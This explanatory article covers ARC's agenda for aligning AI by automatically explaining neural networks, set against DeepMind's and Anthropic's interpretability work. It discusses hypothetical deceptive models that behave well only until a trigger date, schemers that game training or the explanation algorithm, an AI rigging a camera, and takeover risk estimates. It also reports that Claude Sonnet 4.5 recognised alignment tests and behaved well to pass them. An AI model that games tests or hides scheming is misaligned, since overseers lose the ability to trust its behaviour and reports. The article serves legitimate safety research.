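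Christiano wrote in the same discussion, "We can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks", and said that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. ARC's success on the 10-weight network doesn't contradict this, because people did that analysis by hand, whereas ARC wants a method that finds explanations automatically and scales as well as training does.

Christiano describes the plan as resting on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and he gives this less than even odds. His reason for optimism about the second bet is that mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand too, so gradient descent might be able to explain what it finds. AlgZoo is discouraging for this bet, since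 a computer can train a 432-weight network quickly and ARC has failed to explain one after a long effort. But it isn't a direct test, because nobody knows how to set up the search for explanations that the bet is about. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, while Matolcsi put the chance at roughly zero.

### Facts that the model can't explain

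Even a method that explained all of AlgZoo might not work on a language model. Finding the second-largest number in a list is a mathematical task, so in principle everything about a network that does it has an explanation. But when the language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama", the reason is an election and the events that led to it, none of which are in the weights. Matolcsi calls this an *empirical regularity*, a brute fact that the model picked up from its data. In 2025 he thought ARC was most likely to fail at dealing with such facts, and noticed that his colleagues often postponed other hard questions until they had solved this one.

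The problem is deciding what an explanation can leave unexplained. If "'Obama' follows 'Barack'" can be taken as a given, then "the model behaves well when asked to" could be too. That explanation would fit every test but be useless, because a deceptive model also behaves well in tests. ARC needs an explanation of a deceptive model to break its good behaviour down into parts such as "it wants power" and "behaving well in tests helps it get power".

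ARC's plan at the time was to score explanations for covering important things, without specifying exactly which things they had to cover. A search with limited compute would then cover the easiest and most important first. Matolcsi thought this could fail whether or not the score rewarded connecting facts. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately. But if the score rewarded such discoveries, the search could use all its compute rediscovering physics that the model hasn't learned, and never reach the part of the network that plans a betrayal. If the score didn't reward connecting facts, the search might also leave the betrayal unexplained.

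One of the plan's defenders replied that gradient descent already solves a problem like this. It trains a network to memorise "Obama" and to find a general rule about falling fruit just by reducing the loss, without anyone specifying which approach to use for each. A good loss for explanations might lead to the same choices. Matolcsi answered that the preference for simplicity that makes gradient descent work doesn't prevent scheming. The search for explanations would have to favour simplicity in much the same way and yet reliably expose a scheme, even when exposing it didn't simplify anything.

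ARC also considered directing the search with the slow catastrophe detector from its work on rare outputs. A search for an explanation of why the detector never fires should concentrate on whatever in the model affects the detector. But ARC had no method for tracing that influence back through the detector and into the model.

Explanations that appeal to goals cause similar trouble. People expect to find food in a shop, without knowing where it came from, because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. An explanation of a complicated plan will probably need steps like this. But "the AI wants the camera to show a diamond, and it is competent" explains a picture of a safe diamond equally well whether the AI guarded the diamond or rigged the camera. Matolcsi never learned how ARC would decide how far an explanation may rely on goals.

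### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered these objections in 2026, after his return. He said that ARC had been willing to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as the chess rule of thumb that a queen is worth nine pawns, and he agreed that this was worrying. If the value of a queen needs no explanation, it is hard to say why the model's honesty should need one. ARC now aims to explain *everything* in a purely computational system, and relies on empirical regularities only for systems whose inputs come from an unknown source. For example, in a match between two chess programs, the effect of losing a queen should follow from the programs themselves.

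He also thinks ARC no longer has to divide its effort between different things to explain. Under the 2025 plan, π was an answer to a particular question, so the plan needed a way to choose the questions. Now π is meant to describe all the structure a model has learned, using about as many numbers as the model has weights. π leaves out anything without structure, which the estimator handles by computing for longer, as it does for random networks. A very specific question may need extra advice about as long as the question.

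With real data, Christiano would first learn facts about the data and then, taking those facts as given, deduce the model's behaviour from its weights. The facts should be as simple as possible. "'Obama' follows 'Barack'" is simple, and a tiny part of the model's weights can represent it. "The model always behaves well when asked" sounds as simple in English, but he regards it as about as complicated as the model itself. For example, predicting the letter-answering network's outputs from the statement "it answers honestly" would require knowing the honest answer to every letter. A much simpler fact is that every training letter has a date before 2032. Together with the weights, this fact explains the honest answers and shows that they depend on the date.

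This largely answers the question of where to draw the line. A purely computational system needs no line, so ARC can't excuse a failure there by calling something a brute fact. For real data, the preference for simple facts gives ARC a reason to accept "Obama" and reject "behaves well" without anyone having to decide which facts look dangerous. ARC has not tested this argument on any network.

The reply about how to divide effort mostly moves the difficulty elsewhere. ARC no longer has to choose which structure to explain because it now proposes to explain all of it, but it can't yet do that even for a network with 432 weights. Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps. He also accepts that the data raises the same problem of dividing effort, because someone has to decide which facts about the world to learn.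 His answer is to learn whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, because the model can't have learned more than that from its training. If this works, the search wouldn't spend effort discovering facts, such as the law of gravity, that the model never learned.

He partly agreed with Matolcsi about goals. If an AI builds another AI to do its job, ARC's methods can't guarantee that the new one is aligned, and the first AI will also be uncertain whether it is. ARC would offer AI researchers the same techniques it offers human researchers. Matolcsi said he no longer knew the work well enough to respond.

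### Sampling the world but not the model

Learning facts from data means assuming that unseen data resembles seen data, which ARC forbids when it analyses a model. Winer thinks this assumption is unavoidable when learning about the world, because deduction cannot reveal how many people ask a chatbot for help with homework and how many for advice about relationships. He treats models differently because gradient descent has heavily optimised their weights to look good to people, "and quite possibly to fool us", whereas nothing has optimised nature in this way. An estimator can therefore learn about the world from samples, as long as it deduces what the model does with them.

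Separating the two can also make estimates more accurate. Suppose x comes from a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown average μ, and we want to estimate the average of x² from 100 samples. The direct method averages the squared samples and has an expected squared error of (2 + 4μ²)/100. The other method uses the samples only to estimate μ, then calculates μ² + 1, and has an expected squared error of about 4μ²/100. If μ is 0.5, the errors are 0.03 and about 0.01, so the second method has about a third of the error with the same data.

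Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, in which somebody plants misleading examples in the training data. This exception could be large for AI agents, because what an agent reads depends partly on what it and other AI systems have already done, so its inputs are no longer simply samples of nature.

ARC has done little concrete work on real data. It could postpone the problem by having another network generate the inputs from random numbers, which would make the whole question computational. But that network would have to learn from real data, and ARC would have to explain it too. One ARC researcher conceded to Matolcsi in 2025 that no realistic use of the methods could avoid empirical regularities. Christiano is still willing to set these regularities aside until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings, because he expects that if the plan fails, it will probably fail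 in those settings too.

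## Whether ARC gave up its original premise

ARC started out looking for ways to align a model that nobody understood, and it now wants to explain everything a model has learned. How much changed in between depends on what each scheme requires:

| Scheme | Access to the model | Who or what must understand it | What the loss can depend on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Its answers | Nobody | How well it matches the team's answers to training questions | The model behaves well only where the team checks |
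| ELK | Its activations | A reporter, well enough to answer people's questions | The reporter's answers about what is really happening | The reporter gives the answer a deceived person would give |
| MAD | Its weights and activations, plus trusted data | An algorithm that uses an explanation π | Whether π accounts for a particular output | The test flags harmless novelties or passes a betrayal |
| Mechanistic estimation | Its weights, and probably a record of its training | An algorithm that uses π | Estimated behaviour on inputs nobody can produce | Nobody finds π, or π omits a correlation that matters |

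Of the four schemes, only amplification is a behavioural method. ARC moved beyond purely behavioural methods with ELK in December 2021, almost a year before it published anything on heuristic arguments. The later move from ELK to explanations required a fuller understanding of the model, because ELK needs a reporter that can find a few facts in the predictor's activations, whereas the last two schemes need an algorithm that can account for the predictor's behaviour. None of the four requires a person to understand the network.

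### From an extra check to the main task

In February 2018, Christiano listed transparency as one of three tools for the worst case, to be used alongside amplification. That same year, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. Its operators can either approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. In this example, the operators can't follow the AI's argument. If a team of assistants could split it into steps that people could check, the operators would never have to examine the network.

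By the end of 2021, reading the model's activations was part of ARC's main proposal. A year later, in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC was "tentatively optimistic" that likely forms of mechanistic interpretability would be enough for its plans. It also expected that anything blocking its own approach would probably block interpretability too. But it warned that an explanation might seem right to a person without being a valid heuristic argument, in which case ARC would need something more ambitious than interpretability researchers usually aim for.

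In 2026 Christiano went further in *Returning to ARC*, placing the incomprehensibility of neural networks "at the root of the alignment problem". He writes that when a model fails, nobody can tell from its activations that something has gone wrong, so people have to wait and see whether anything terrible happens.

In 2018, the amplified overseer was supposed to examine the model, as an addition to a method that worked without it. The whole plan in 2026 depends on an algorithm explaining the model.

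The best evidence that Christiano has changed his mind is a footnote to the same post. In it, he writes that he is mostly proud of his 2016 essay on prosaic alignment, but thinks it focused too much on new methods and that he underrated scientific understanding at the time. He now thinks building that understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work.

But Christiano's admission in the footnote is mainly about how the whole field should divide its time. He contrasts scientific understanding with the search for "fundamentally new methods", which he thinks still deserves a bit of effort, and ARC's plan for a new kind of loss function is one such method. He also doesn't take back the claim he defended against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that alignment research could go ahead without a theory of intelligence.

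ARC did give up the hope that a good enough overseer could make a model safe by judging only its answers, though Christiano had doubted this since 2018.

### Two models with the same loss

Christiano gave up purely behavioural training because it can't distinguish two models that act alike in training. The network that answers letters honestly until 2032 has the same training loss L(θ) as one that gives the same answers until then and stays honest afterwards.

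A mechanistic loss adds a term for what the network would do elsewhere. One way to write it is

L_mech(θ) = L(θ) + λ G(θ, π, D′),

where D′ describes the letters the network may receive after training, G estimates the share it would answer dishonestly, and λ sets how much this counts. Suppose a quarter of the letters in D′ date from 2032 or later. An accurate G is 0 for the honest network and 0.25 for the other, so with λ = 10 the dishonest network's loss is 2.5 higher. Training can penalise it before it has given a single dishonest answer.

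If the developers could produce letters from 2032 that the network couldn't distinguish from real ones, they could include them in ordinary training. The extra term is useful when they can describe such letters but can't produce them.

In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano contrasts two strategies. One is to train on ordinary inputs and adjust the architecture, the penalties or the order of the examples until the model also behaves well on other inputs. This assumes that the adjustments make a difference, which they might not if capable models robustly learn *training-gaming*, doing whatever training is most likely to reward. The other strategy, which ARC is pursuing, is to include the model's behaviour on other inputs in the loss. Christiano thinks this would probably work even if competitive reinforcement learning always led to training-gaming.

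He concedes that ARC can't avoid generalisation altogether, because D′ for the real world has to come from data, and what a system learns from that data has to hold in new situations.

Another commenter asked why a model would not game the explanation instead, or the algorithm that finds it. Christiano answered that an adversarial model can control its behaviour to look like a good model in training. But he said a mechanistic loss would detect how the model is thinking and penalise thinking that leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. ARC would still test any such algorithm against a model that is trying to get a low loss, and against a schemer that wants a low loss so it can take over later.

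This answer works if G is accurate, because the dishonest network could then lower the extra term only by becoming less likely to lie. But suppose one unusual arrangement of the weights makes G return 0 for a network that lies a quarter of the time. That network again has the same loss as the honest one. Training can produce it without the network representing the flaw in G or planning to exploit it, because gradient descent moves towards any weights that lower the loss. Christiano's 2018 warning about training away whatever an overseer finds applies here too.

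The commenter's question therefore becomes how accurate G is on weights that training has selected to make it look good. If the matching sampling principle holds, there is a good explanation for every choice of weights, which would rule out large blind spots, but ARC has proved its results only for random weights. Matching sampling also wouldn't be enough to catch very rare betrayals, since sampling misses them too. For those, ARC needs estimates for trained networks to be much better than sampling, which it hopes is possible.

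### What ARC kept

ARC still wants to align a neural network trained by gradient descent. Christiano thinks his 2016 guess about what transformative AI would look like describes the systems of 2026 well. He expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years.

The aligned system also still has to be competitive. Christiano wants an exhaustive explanation, and for larger models he plans to use more computation rather than leave out detail. But he says ARC is prepared to abandon any method that "doesn't scale as well as the training process itself".

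ARC's approach still doesn't require people to understand the network. *Competing with sampling* says an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. It says nearly all other interpretability research aims for a "partial, human understanding", while ARC aims for a "full, algorithmic understanding".

A commenter asked Christiano what an explanation of a strong chess program, such as Leela Chess Zero, would look like. He expects such an explanation to be about as hard to find as one for a language model. An algorithm with the explanation should be able to predict match results, and also to find some of the positions where the program plays badly, by identifying the assumptions its good play depends on and breaking them. It should also recognise when the program has decided not to play well, and find changes that would make this less likely.

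Predicting a match requires an explanation of both programs. If the opponent is hand-written, people would also have to write part of its explanation by hand. Christiano conjectures that this is not much harder than designing the program was.

He says the explanation "would definitely not" let anyone teach a person the rules of chess, because no person had a part in defining it. It would also never include a statement that the program had stopped trying, though the estimated chance of winning would be lower in the games where it had. Given the rules separately, the algorithm could estimate better than sampling how often the program would attempt an illegal move.

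This could avoid the choice Christiano described in 2018. The operators of the AI that designs a particle accelerator could ask for the estimated probability that building it would cause a disaster, and approve or reject the design without following the physics. They would still have to trust the estimator, and someone would have to define "disaster" precisely enough for the estimator to use.

ARC's position therefore remains close to the 2016 essay's. ARC still works without a theory of intelligence and still accepts that a network may be opaque to people. It no longer accepts a network that is opaque to algorithms, but the 2016 essay took no position on that.

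### Readable explanations and complete ones

Two of the best-known interpretability teams scaled back their goals while ARC was becoming more ambitious. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that the company's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a network's activations into features that people can label. The features reproduced the activations only approximately, and the remaining error showed no sign of going away. The team now measures its progress on practical tasks using current models, and starts with the simplest method that might work.

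Its main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. The researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted that direction from the activations as the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals. The pair of prompts also worked better than sparse autoencoders, which the field had put enormous effort into.

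Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Its long-term goal had been "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by splitting them into parts that people can interpret. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to find out why its models misbehaved. Another is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so monitors that read only its outputs and written reasoning may miss more.

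Neither team argues that complete explanation is impossible. Google DeepMind can't rule out that it would work with more time and investment, and calls it "one bet among several". The team's preference depends partly on wanting results within about ten years, and it particularly values work that produces them within two to five. In the Claude example, partial understanding was enough to repair a broken test, but the researchers knew what to look for and could observe the behaviour change. Partial understanding is no substitute for what ARC wants, because it gives less protection against a model whose one dangerous mechanism lies in the unexplained part.

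The team also argues that researchers should judge ambitious work by its results on tasks, because it is easy to mistake interesting findings for progress. ARC partly agrees. Hilton has presented the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability that is tied to practical value, since an explanation must produce estimates at least as good as sampling. But ARC's tests use random networks and the tiny AlgZoo models, while Google DeepMind's team wants results on modern models. Christiano told a commenter that he really likes ambitious interpretability and thinks ARC's version is more promising. He considers both extremely hard and understands why others prefer something more pragmatic.

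Networks may also be easier for people to read than many researchers feared. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examines InceptionV1, an early image model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons seemed to have a clear role. The usual explanation was that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata instead blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons become easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights.

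This is good news for people who want to read networks, but it doesn't give ARC what it needs. Knowing what five neurons do in the 432-weight AlgZoo network was not enough to calculate its accuracy efficiently. The descriptions of the neurons would also have to be precise enough to combine, and their error would have to be known.

In a long comment on ARC's research overview, a critic questioned whether heuristic arguments are the right foundation. The critic liked the work as a study of which parts of a system can be treated as noise or as independent, but found little evidence that an account of independence could support everything ARC wanted to build on it. The comment compares ARC with Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple rules. They can be interesting without being the basis of physics. ARC had also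 not offered a guess the critic wanted about a real case, such as which independence assumption suits the random texture of a cat's fur in a network that recognises or draws cats.

ARC conceded part of this in its reply. It defended the search for a mathematical notion of explanation but was less attached to its own version, and admitted that in hindsight it had focused too much on one narrow form. It also argued that interpretability based on human descriptions had so far done little to beat simple baselines on practical tasks. The critic thought this was the wrong test for a young science, since Darwin deserved credit before anyone used his ideas to breed better crops.

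The critic's best point is that an assumption about real networks can be both robust and informative. ARC avoids such assumptions because training might break them, and its original aim was a strategy that works whatever is inside the model. Some of the most useful assumptions in physics remain true when the system changes slightly, and trained networks may have similarly stable properties, such as rough symmetries or processes that separate by scale. A theory that used these properties might be much simpler than one that has to cover every possible network. This fits ARC's own experience, since its best results depend on the strong assumption that the weights are random. But its worst-case method could make it slow to benefit if such properties are discovered.

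### A backup plan

Christiano doesn't expect the world to need ARC's methods in most cases. In *Returning to ARC* he calls them "the most promising single backup plan" if "more prosaic methods" fail. By "prosaic" he means techniques that developers already use or are close to using, which is narrower than his 2016 usage, when the word would have covered ARC's methods too.

He gives those techniques a 20 to 30 per cent chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman. By breaking down, he means that nobody could use them to get competitive work from an AI without the AI taking over. He sorts most current research into three groups. Some researchers try to influence how models generalise, which fails if capable models learn to game their training however developers train them. Others try to stop a misaligned model from doing harm, which fails once people can't recognise a malicious action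 even when somebody points it out. A third group tries to detect misalignment, but a developer who detects it can do little beyond more of the other two or slowing down.

If these methods break down, Christiano thinks a successful effort to slow AI development would probably gain months or years. A four-year delay would be very hard to achieve, even after dramatic evidence of danger. People would spend much of that time on immediate threats, and they might not understand an AI's solutions quickly enough to trust them. He therefore wants ARC to do some of the thinking in advance. He doubts that seeing the methods fail would teach researchers much, because a model that hacks a company for reward and one that tries to take over a government could have the same motive but different levels of ability. In 2016, he gave similar reasons for starting early.

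One commenter objected that existing techniques can't be said to scale to superhuman AI when they don't align current systems. The commenter argued that most alignment work in practice is reinforcement learning with hand-adjusted rewards, and that recent cybersecurity incidents occurred at roughly similar rates in all models, despite large differences in how much developers had invested in alignment. Christiano replied that developers could push existing methods, including reward adjustment, much harder than they do now. He is more optimistic than the commenter that such adjustments would help.

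He presents this as one of the main arguments against working at ARC. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that developers use them too poorly to prevent a takeover. In that case, better use of them would help more than a new theory. His overall probability of a takeover, which includes this case, is also around 20 to 30 per cent, so "fairly likely" must mean well under one in three. He calls this a bit of a coincidence. Some of the worlds where the methods break down avoid a takeover, because people find another approach or agree not to build the dangerous system.

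The idea of a backup predates Christiano's return. On an earlier page, ARC wrote that it expected current methods to lead to severe misalignment if developers scaled them up far enough, but that practitioners might adapt before this became catastrophic. Its work would reduce the risk by making scalable methods available sooner. In 2021 Christiano told Filan that failing to align AI made the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. He thought a complete failure would destroy nearly all of the future's value, so he must already have considered that outcome unlikely.

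This division of labour explains why ARC can keep working on a plan that will probably fail. To achieve the ambitious goals to which Christiano gives a 10 per cent chance, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real data, and answer questions that sampling can't. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of a takeover by a couple of per cent of its size, for instance from 20 to 19.6 per cent. One set of numbers that would give this result is a four-point increase in the chance of success, if success halved the risk:

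0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, and 20% × (1 − 0.02) = 19.6%.

The estimate depends on guesses nobody can check, but the bet on finding explanations is easier to test. Christiano thinks that if ARC is going to fail, it has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
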